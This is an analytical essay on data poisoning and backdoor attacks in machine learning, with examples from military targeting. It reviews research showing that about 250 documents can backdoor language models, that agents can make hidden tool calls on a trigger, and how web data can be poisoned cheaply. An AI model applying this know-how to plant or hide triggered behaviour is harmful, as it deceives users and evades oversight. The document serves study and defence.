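Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared indiscriminate poisoning with backdoors on small pictures of digits and clothes. They used three simple classifiers and 8,000 training images. Giving random wrong labels to a fifth of the digits lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points in the worst-affected classifier and by less than 1 point in the most resistant one. When they put a small white square on 5 to 20 percent of the images and changed the labels to one chosen class, the classifiers assigned images with the square to that class at least 96.7 percent of the time. Accuracy on normal images never fell by more than 3.3 points.

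Random wrong labels are a weak attack because they push the model in different directions and largely cancel out. The backdoor samples all train the model to do the same thing, so an attacker who wants control needs less poisoned data than one who only wants to cause damage, at least in this small experiment.

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned sample has the correct label, so a person who checks the data finds nothing wrong. Attackers can use it for more than one goal. In a targeted attack, they might alter genuine photographs of buses very slightly, so that a network represents them almost as it represents a certain tank. Annotators still label the photographs as buses. When the network learns to call these images buses, it also learns to call the tank a bus. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) puts the usual share of altered images at under 1 percent, and *Have You Poisoned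 My Data?* (2024) notes that the model's general performance doesn't suffer.

*MetaPoison* (2020) points out that an attacker who poisons data in this way doesn't have to control the model's input later. A tank crew would therefore need no paint or patches to get past a drone, but the attacker would have to know the target image in advance, and no enemy can predict the exact frame a drone will record. Cinà and colleagues don't expect an attack designed for one image to work on others, even of the same class. A trigger avoids this problem because the attacker needs to know only the part of the image that they supply.

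### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. Poisoning 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token training set would take 260 million tokens, and few attackers could insert that much text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mostly increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger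 and write normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but on none with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

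Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a clear sign that the text had broken down, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200. They chose gibberish as the attack's goal partly because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

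The researchers got similar results with other behaviours, though not at the same scale. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included poisoned samples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

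The 250-document result is the best known on poisoning, and people easily read too much into it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it applies to making models produce gibberish, and to models much smaller than the leading ones, and doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a large model to steal data. More complicated behaviour probably takes more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 250 documents had no effect at any model size tested when the aim was to make an agent run a command. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

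An attacker who can make a model produce gibberish on cue can choose when it fails but can't control what it writes. This could still be useful to an enemy who wanted an intelligence service's software to fail on certain documents, but it falls well short of the ability to plant a false report in them.

### When a single sample is enough

A larger training set protected the owner in the bus example, but it doesn't always. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one sample can plant a backdoor in some simple models, even if the attacker has never seen any of the other training data.

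Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. Training keeps the weights small unless errors justify larger ones, and a setting C determines how much each error counts. The attacker adds one sample of length r that points in a random direction. Until the classifier scores this sample at 1 or more, the sample pulls the weights in its own direction with strength r. Each of the n clean samples may pull the other way, but only with the part of it that lies along the same direction. If no clean sample is longer than R, and at most a fraction τ of its length lies along that direction, the planted sample is certain to win when

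```
r × (r − n × τ × R)  >  1 / C
```

The attacker then sets off the backdoor by adding a multiple of the planted sample to an input. If clean inputs always score between −B and B, adding B times the planted sample is enough:

```
new score  =  old score + B × (score of the planted sample)  ≥  −B + B × 1  =  0
```

Any score of zero or above falls in the attacker's class, so every input altered in this way ends up there.

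If R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, r has to be slightly more than 100 with 1,000 clean samples and slightly more than 1,000 with 10,000. As in the bus example, a more extreme sample makes up for dilution. But if the clean data have no component in the planted direction, τ is zero and the number of clean samples drops out of the formula, so a planted sample slightly longer than 1 works against any number of them.

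Peinemann and colleagues extended the proof to multi-layer ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. In their experiments, which included spam detection and image recognition, one planted sample achieved 100 percent success even when it was far shorter than the formulas require. The attacker needs to know details of the owner's system, including the size of the training set, the training method and its settings, and the range of the clean data. For multi-layer networks, the attacker also needs a limit on how sharply the output changes near the planted sample. The researchers didn't study whether an owner would notice the sample, but a simple check on length would catch one 100 times longer than any other.

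No such proof exists for language models, but the case of τ = 0 suggests why Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant number. A trigger phrase that never occurs in normal text is a bit like a direction unused in the clean data. Billions of clean tokens contain no information about what should follow the phrase, so they can't contradict the poison. Souly and colleagues mention another possible reason: larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution.

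### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work when it would otherwise fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists for other users to the training data, written without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

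Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave the cause unclear, because each contains both a number task and the name Michael. Training then tends to connect German with the number task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The added lists have the task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

```
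share of the behaviour that appears  =  1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c) )
```

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. For a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 percent, and adding 100,000 clean ones gives 76 percent. Clarke and colleagues picked the constants for illustration, so the match with the experiment is less impressive than it looks.

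The term c/n_p doesn't shrink when clean data grows, so the model implies a minimum amount of poison. In the experiment, about 500 poisoned lists were enough when mixed with 100,000 clean ones. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the poisoning produced no German.

This result is consistent with the finding that clean data makes no difference, because the fine-tuning sets used by Souly and colleagues always paired the poisoned requests with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, so the model already had both kinds to compare. An owner who trains a trial model on a contractor's batch alone, sees nothing odd and then mixes the batch into a larger set could therefore get a backdoor that the trial didn't show.

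### How poison damages ordinary performance

When the attacker simply wants a worse model, the share of poison matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

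```
damage  ≈  constant × ε^a
```

The exponent a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This is odd, because we would expect exactly 2 for smooth models. Training on clean data brings the weights to a minimum of the loss on that data. A small amount of poison moves them a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum grows with the square of the distance, so it should grow as ε².

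Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent by rare, extreme examples that carry real information. Their argument resembles the choice of a cap for the buses. Suppose the chance that a genuine value exceeds u falls as 1/u^q. A cap at T then removes about 1/T^(q−1) from the true average, while poison that sits at the cap shifts the average by about ε × T. A low cap loses too much information and a high one lets in too much poison. The best cap makes the two errors equal:

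```
1/T^(q−1)  =  ε × T      so   T = ε^(−1/q)
each error  =  ε^(1 − 1/q)
damage      =  error squared  =  ε^(2 − 2/q)
```

For q = 2, the damage is proportional to ε when data is plentiful. When the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, their exponent is q/(q + 2), so the damage is proportional to the square root of ε. Filtering out 99 percent of the poison would then reduce the damage to a tenth of its original level, compared with a ten-thousandth under the square law. They confirmed these exponents in simulations of a simplified model, but present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

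They didn't study backdoors, so their theory can't be used to confirm or refute the figure of 250 documents. It is consistent with the one-sample proof on ordinary performance, in which Peinemann and colleagues show that the effect of their single sample on clean inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the training set grows. In both theories, a tiny share of poison does very little visible damage, but the one-sample proof shows that it can still plant a backdoor. An owner who tests only ordinary accuracy will therefore probably miss a backdoor planted with a little poison, though they would probably catch an attacker who used a lot of it to cause damage.

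### Buying old domains and editing Wikipedia

The researchers in these experiments controlled the training sets, so they did not have to get poison into anyone else's data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could do that.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on the list expire, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself.

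They also found a weakness in datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying followed a predictable order, so an attacker could time a false edit to land shortly before the copy. The edit would stay in the dataset even after moderators had removed it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could change up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

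At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They informed the maintainers, who added integrity checks to six of the ten datasets. These checks compare each download with a fingerprint of the original file, so the $60 figure is out of date for those six. The checks also reject images that a site has merely resized or compressed again.

### Planting comments across the web

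Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and strangers can write on many of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on such a page would end up in a training set.

They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. They then replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages with those comments, 28.8 percent passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 percent of these passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality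 filter:

```
filters    =  0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471  ≈  5.5%
inclusion  =  3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%    ≈  0.13%

pages to try for 250 poisoned documents  =  250 / 0.0013  ≈  190,000
```

Automated software could plausibly attempt 190,000 pages. That figure includes pages without comment sections, where the attempt fails immediately, so an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 successful comments. But Graf and colleagues also found that about 23 percent of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. An attacker who could comment only on those would have to try roughly 820,000 pages.

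The researchers didn't post anything on real websites, and they acknowledge that the true number of usable pages may be smaller because of bot protection. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently. The researchers found that advertisements wouldn't work, because the page text that crawlers save doesn't include the text of ads.

This estimate is also hard to combine with the figure of 250, because the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. It is uncertain whether 250 comments with about 3 percent as much text would have the same effect. Gibberish poison is also easy to remove. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in better English before training on it, and in a test by Graf and colleagues, only 1.2 percent of the gibberish survived this. Claims that one company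 is better than another survived 65.3 percent of the time, because they look like normal prose.

To find out what such claims do, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, for example Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured name, compared with a clean model of the same size. With 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, the results were:

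| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Poisoned pretraining data shifted the preferences of large and small models about equally, but fine-tuning removed more of the shift from the larger ones. A hundredth as much poison still shifted the largest model's preferences by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after. That dose was, by a rough calculation, 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to shift a preference by 2 points, which seems like a lot of work for such a small effect.

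Larger models are not always safer. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data better in larger models. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may correct a general bias without changing behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

### The objection that military data are closed

An armed force can make the most precise poisoning attacks harder by keeping its training data secret and closed to outsiders. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* describes a clean-label attack that assumes the attacker knows the owner's model architecture and training procedure. If these were secret too, an enemy would have to rely on a stand-in, which would make the attack less reliable.

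The objection is weaker against poisoning as a whole, because few military models learn only from secret data. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that an attacker may not need to breach a classified system and can leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up. Attackers have at least four routes.

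Public pretraining is the widest route for poison. The made-up detector began as a downloaded model and Maven incorporated a commercial one, so poison in the public data behind either would be there before any classified work began. Hu and colleagues found that later training on clean, private data didn't reliably remove the behavior their poison had planted. But the attacker doesn't know which force will use the model, for what purpose or after what further training.

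An adversary could also poison training data more directly, through contractors. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside firms, which an adversary might infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less. Military image sets can be small, and 250 altered images would make up half a percent of a set of 50,000. An annotator could add that many in an ordinary week's work, and would also know the labels and the kind of images used, which an outsider has to guess.

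Shared datasets spread poisoned data from one force to others. If several allies pool their labelled images, an attacker only has to get a poisoned sample past the least careful contributor to reach them all. Cinà and colleagues explain that owners use outside data despite the risk because many lack the time and money to collect and label their own. This applies to small allies as much as to small companies.

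Secrecy protects least against poisoning through captured imagery, because the enemy decides what the footage shows. The labels may all be correct, as in a clean-label attack. But the enemy can't edit pixels or see which frames the engineers keep, so how much it could achieve through its behavior in front of the camera is a separate question.

The public record has examples of poisoned systems but not of poisoned weapons. Cinà and colleagues include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make offensive statements in 2016. Hershkovitz's primer also begins with Tay, and none of its four main cases concerns a military model. The lack of public military cases is weak evidence of safety, since a force that found poisoning in its own targeting software would have good reason not to announce it, and it might never notice a well-made backdoor.

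## The enemy's own behaviour as training data

A system that learns to recognise an enemy learns from what the enemy does in view of its sensors. If the enemy behaves one way while the owner is collecting data and another way later, the model will make mistakes even though every record is authentic, every label is correct, and the enemy has not broken into any of the owner's systems.

An enemy can poison a model's training data by staging the events recorded in it, without forging or altering any data. A decoy, by contrast, fools a model that has finished training. Hershkovitz describes cryptographic signatures that protect data from the moment of collection, but notes that they rely on a trustworthy source. A signature can prove that a certain drone filmed a certain tank on a certain day, but not that the tank's crew was behaving as it would in a war.

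### A convoy in peacetime

Suppose Blue wants a model that finds Red's mobile missile launchers in aerial images. In every exercise, Red sends each launcher out with three escort trucks, and none of its other vehicles travel in fours. Blue collects 10,000 images over five years, and its analysts label them all correctly. A tarpaulin often hides the launcher's outline, but the convoy is visible in nearly every picture, so training gives the convoy more weight:

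```
score  =  3 × (convoy of four)  +  1 × (launcher's outline)  −  2
answer =  "launcher" if the score is above zero
```

When war comes, Red sends the launchers out alone and groups ordinary trucks in fours:

| What the camera films | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher in a convoy, as in exercises | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | Launcher |
| Launcher alone | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | Not a launcher |
| Four ordinary trucks | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 | Launcher |

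Blue's tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the test images came from the same exercises as the training images. Another 10,000 images of exercises wouldn't have helped either. They would show how launchers look in peacetime, which is useful in war only if some feature stays the same, such as an engine's heat, which Red can't easily change.

This lets Red cause two errors of its choosing without access to Blue's computers. But it works only if Blue's model has learned to rely on the convoy. Red can't read the model's weights to check, and testing the trick before the war would give it away. Red can only make the false clue so consistent and so easy to see that a model is likely to learn it.

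### War reserve modes

Armed forces have long done something similar with radar. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual *Electronic Warfare* (2012) defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and procedures of sensors, communications and other equipment that will help if they are "unknown to or misunderstood by opposing commanders before they are used". An air-defence radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns in every exercise and keep another for war. Opposing aircraft compare the signals they receive with a library of known radars, and the library has no entry for the reserved mode.

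Such a library doesn't need machine learning, so reserve modes are mainly evidence that armed forces are willing to hide their wartime behaviour for years. A learned system makes the problem harder in one respect. Analysts who write a library know which characteristics each entry relies on and can ask which ones the enemy could change, but Blue's engineers may not know that their model relies on the convoy. But a learned system might also detect traits of a transmitter that stay the same in every mode and that no analyst would think to list.

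The doctrine manual's remedy is "electronic warfare reprogramming", which means altering sensing systems, or the tactics for using them, after confirming a change in equipment, tactics or signals. Like retraining, it usually starts after the enemy has revealed the new behaviour.

Reserve modes used to depend on hardware. Terma's *Spectrum warfare*, an article from a defence company, explains that Western intelligence could develop countermeasures with confidence once it had identified the modes. But JED's *Electronic warfare vying for control of the electromagnetic spectrum* (2026) describes modern threats as reprogrammable, with waveforms that change almost instantly in response to battlefield events. An enemy with a reprogrammable radar may not have to keep a mode secret for years, because its engineers can write a new one during the war.

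### When a learner can correct for an opponent who adapts

Banks and email providers face a milder form of this problem, since loan applicants and spammers also change their behaviour to get past a model. Researchers study such cases under the name strategic classification. In the usual version, which *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) traces to Hardt and colleagues (2016), people see the classifier and then alter their features to get a favourable answer. Altering them takes money or effort, and whoever trains the classifier knows how much.

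The learner can use that knowledge to correct for the changes. Suppose a model scores vehicles by how civilian they look. Without disguise, every military vehicle scores below 5 and every civilian one scores 5 or more. Disguise can add up to 2 points before it becomes more trouble than it is worth. If the model passes anything that scores 5, a military truck with a natural score of 4 can get through. The owner therefore raises the bar to 7:

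```
military vehicle with full disguise   <  5 + 2  =  7    caught
civilian vehicle that also adapts     ≥  5 + 2  =  7    passes
```

The comparison with war breaks down at the second line. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation harms the learner only when the true answer is negative, because someone who deserves a yes and gets it by manipulation has still received the right answer. A creditworthy applicant has good reason to do that when a bank moves its threshold, but a farmer driving a lorry near the front doesn't know that the threshold has moved, so a correction that does a bank little harm could get civilians killed.

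*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) suggests a partial solution. It shows that a learner can sometimes improve accuracy by revealing a little about the classifier, enough to help qualified people pass without helping unqualified ones. An army could tell civilians how to mark their vehicles, but the enemy could copy the markings.

Another approach is to train on features as they would look after people had adapted. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that this requires a routine for calculating how they would respond. Blue could simulate many paint schemes this way, but it would think to simulate a launcher without a convoy only if it already suspected that the convoy mattered.

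A learner who doesn't know people's costs of altering their features can sometimes learn from experience. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who sees only the altered features. For a broad family of costs, it gives a method that does nearly as well over many rounds as the best single classifier chosen in hindsight, even allowing for how people would have responded to that classifier.

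Red's deception gets around this guarantee. The theory generally assumes opponents who respond to the current classifier for immediate gain. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) calls them "myopically rational", and its example is a spammer who wants to get an email through. Red lets Blue recognise its launchers in every exercise so that it can surprise Blue once, in a war. If Blue's model is right about 1,000 exercises and wrong about one war, its error rate is about 0.1 percent. A theory that adds up mistakes over many rounds would count that as a success.

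The order of moves also differs. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the learner commits to a classifier and people then respond. Red, by contrast, moves both before Blue, by choosing what to show in exercises, and after, by choosing how to fight. Blue gets the information it needs only in the last round.

Once a war is under way there are many rounds again, and Blue can retrain between them. The theory of performative prediction deals with models whose use changes the data they will meet later. Suppose Blue's drones search for supply trucks at the distance behind the front where last month's footage showed them, and Red moves its trucks back in response:

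```
trucks' distance next month  =  10 km  +  e × (distance Blue searches this month)
```

e measures how strongly Red reacts. If e is 0.5 and Blue starts by searching at 10 kilometres, the trucks move to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and settle near 20, where retraining no longer changes the model. If e is 1, they move back another 10 kilometres every month and Blue always searches 10 kilometres short. Roughly speaking, retraining catches up when each change in the model provokes a smaller change in the enemy's behaviour. This is more likely when changing is hard, as with moving a depot, than when it is easy, as with repainting a truck. Even when e is 1, Blue benefits because Red's trucks have to drive further.

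### What Tay learned from its users

Some systems keep learning while people use them, so an outsider can influence them without waiting for the next round of retraining. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to learn conversational patterns from people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, because it was posting racist statements and denying the Holocaust. Hershkovitz treats this as poisoning through real-time learning. The users had chosen to send genuine messages and had not forged any data.

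It is less clear how much Tay learned from them. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but, as PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* notes, didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that when a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Parroting requires no learning, and it gives a user complete control over one tweet but no influence over what Tay tells anyone else. Learning would be much more serious because it would let that user affect other people's conversations. The public evidence doesn't show how much of each took place.

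Some tweets by Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, may not have resulted from users' influence. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Tay gave nearly identical replies about Gamergate, an online controversy over video games, so journalists suspected that Microsoft's staff had edited or hard-coded them. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers can make a public chatbot post offensive things within a day, but much weaker evidence that they can teach one whatever they like.

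### Retraining on combat footage in Ukraine

Military models more often learn in batches. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, the models became less useful when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along the roads. This change in behaviour had much the same effect as deliberate deception, though Russia wasn't trying to deceive the models.

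Retraining can repair this sort of damage quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates all the sensors remotely. For video, UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukraine adds new training data every day and that its unmanned systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month.

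It is hard to tell whether this retraining is outpacing Russian adaptation. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that the Avengers system could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the same figure for systems that analyse more than 100,000 drone feeds a month. The ministry may have repeated an old number, or Russian adaptation may have cancelled out the improvements. The figure also can't account for vehicles that neither software nor people noticed. Those vehicles don't become training images either, so the training data over-represents poorly hidden vehicles.

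Retraining also lets the enemy influence the next model. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model in this war would learn from obvious cues such as green paint and the "Z" symbol associated with Russia's invasion. But Russian crews decide whether to paint a Z on a truck, and a model that relied on it would get worse if they stopped.

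An enemy who knew the retraining schedule could exploit it. Suppose the owner retrains a model every month on only the last four weeks of footage. The enemy keeps stripes on all its trucks for four weeks, until no plain trucks are left in the data, then removes the stripes just before an offensive. The new model may no longer recognise a plain truck. Keeping old footage in the training set would largely prevent this. But CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. If those datasets contain only recent footage, the models are probably easier to mislead.

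Sharing data can spread the effect to other armies. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies can train models on Ukraine's battlefield data without the data leaving its protected platform. Another dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026). Russia has a similar service for its own drone developers, according to *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* (Militarnyi). If Russian crews later drop a habit that the Ukrainian footage shows, the British companies' models could all fail in the same way.

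In these accounts from Ukraine, forces change their appearance or movements to avoid being found. None describes a force staging its behaviour to shape an opponent's next model, so this attack remains plausible but has no public example.

### What the deceiver gives up

Deception of this kind has a military cost. If Red's crews always practise in convoys, they will be worse at operating alone. They can rehearse the real plan in simulators or at night, but every outdoor rehearsal risks exposure. If Blue has a 2 percent chance of observing any one rehearsal, its chance of observing at least one in 50 is

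```
1 − 0.98^50  ≈  64%
```

A single recording of a launcher travelling alone won't do much to retrain a model, but it may be enough for an analyst to realise that launchers can do this. Radar modes are easier to hide than launcher movements because crews can practise without transmitting, though they then go to war with a mode they have hardly ever used to transmit.

Other sensors may also give Red away. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that its system uses shape, surface texture and heat together to tell real equipment from decoys. The RAND researchers expected that combining different types of sensor would defeat most attempts to hide. It also works well against a reserved radar mode, which doesn't hide the radar from a camera, but less well against the convoy. A camera, an imaging radar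 and an infrared sensor observing Red's exercises would all have recorded vehicles in fours, and models trained on their data could all learn the same false clue, so Blue needs at least one model that relies on something Red can't change.

Red may also lose a way of communicating. If it has trained its rival's model to treat large exercises as harmless, it can't easily use one as a warning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Chinese military is seeking decision-support systems that use open-source data for strategic decisions. It recommends that the United States invest in deception against Chinese surveillance, but warns that relying on AI to interpret events could make escalation harder to control.

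The advantage is also brief, because the new behaviour becomes training data as soon as Red uses it. If Blue could retrain as quickly as the Zvook team, Red's launchers might have about a week before an update reached Blue's drones. A week's delay would matter little in a war as long as Ukraine's, but a great deal if Red planned to fire most of its missiles in the first few days.

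## Backdoors: hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger

An enemy who stages its own behaviour has to hope that the owner's model learns the false clue. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the clue, or trigger, and makes two demands on the model. It has to produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present, and it has to behave normally the rest of the time:

```
trigger present:   f_w(x) = the attacker's chosen output
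trigger absent:    f_w(x) = what an untampered model would return
```

A backdoored model must misbehave when the trigger appears, or the attacker has no control over it. It must also behave normally the rest of the time, or the owner will probably notice. The trigger can be a mark on an image or a word in a prompt, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* defines it as a condition on anything a language-model system can access, including its memory, documents and tools. A date, a topic or a combination of ordinary words could therefore also work.

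Attack success rate measures how often the trigger works, and clean accuracy measures how well the model performs without it. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. Attackers care about this because a backdoor that responds to near misses will sooner or later go off by accident. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested this way were precise, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models. Too much poisoned data can also make a backdoor less precise. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in agents, the behaviour stopped depending on the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

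### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Engineers test a model on inputs like those they expect in use, and only the attacker has a reason to include the trigger. A backdoored model that behaves normally when the trigger is absent therefore passes such a test as easily as a clean one.

Trying inputs at random doesn't help much. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of candidates is

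```
50,000³  =  1.25 × 10^14
```

Testing every three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about four years at a million tests a second, and a fourth token would multiply that by 50,000. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, a tester can't list all the possibilities. Watching the model in use may not reveal the backdoor either. The agents in *SilentCall* gave the user the same reply whether or not the trigger was present, and made the hidden call in the background when it was.

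### Planted behaviour, plain errors and universal patterns

A model can also fail under a specific condition by accident, as when a detector finds tanks in summer but misses them in snow. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call such weaknesses "natural trojans". They give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass because its training photographs showed them together. An outsider may be unable to tell a natural trojan from a planted one, since they differ only in how they got there.

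Universal perturbations, which are patterns that mislead a network on most images, are harder to distinguish from backdoors because an attacker chooses them too. The attacker computes a universal perturbation for a finished model, but creates a backdoor by changing the model to respond to a trigger, which can be almost anything, such as a sticker or a printed T-shirt. Testers can tell the two apart by applying the trigger to a model trained in the same way without the poisoned data. If the trigger still works, it isn't evidence of a planted backdoor.

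*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the adversary computes a faint pattern on a stand-in model, then poisons the owner's training data with a few images that carry it. The paper compares the smallest share of the training data that various attacks must poison to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. BadNets, an early attack with a simple visible trigger, needed 7 percent, or 3,500 images in a training set of 50,000. A later attack called Narcissus needed 0.05 percent (25 images), and the paper's own attack needed at most 0.01 percent (5 images).

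The proposed explanation is that few training images lie near the boundary between two classes. A handful of relabelled images there can move the boundary a long way because little clean data constrains it. Most ordinary images are too far from the boundary to be affected. But the pattern itself also pulls images towards the attacker's class, so some of the effect might appear even in a model trained only on clean data.

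Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe a backdoor attack in which the attacker leaves the target model unchanged and searches for a mask, a pattern of lighter, darker or distorted regions, that makes it do a second job. In one test, they wanted a model that recognised handwritten digits to tell the letter A from B by answering "4" for A and "8" for B. A program tried many masks, kept the best and varied them. With the winning mask, the model classified 96 percent of 2,000 new letters correctly.

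They then attacked a filter for sexual and violent images. With a mask, the filter's two answers separated faces labelled black from faces labelled white with 73 to 86 percent accuracy, depending on the run. Accuracy for age and gender was only 64 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each search took about five hours and ten million queries.

This attack meets both demands if we take them literally. The mask produces the outputs the attacker wants, and the model, which nobody has altered, behaves normally without it. But the same is true of every universal perturbation, so almost every image recogniser would count as backdoored if these two demands were enough. The definition must also require that somebody changed the system to make the trigger work. Nobody did so here, so the attack is a form of adversarial reprogramming. Cerreta and Costa argue that it differs from reprogramming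 because it uses simple masks and biases already in the model, but that difference in method doesn't make it a backdoor.

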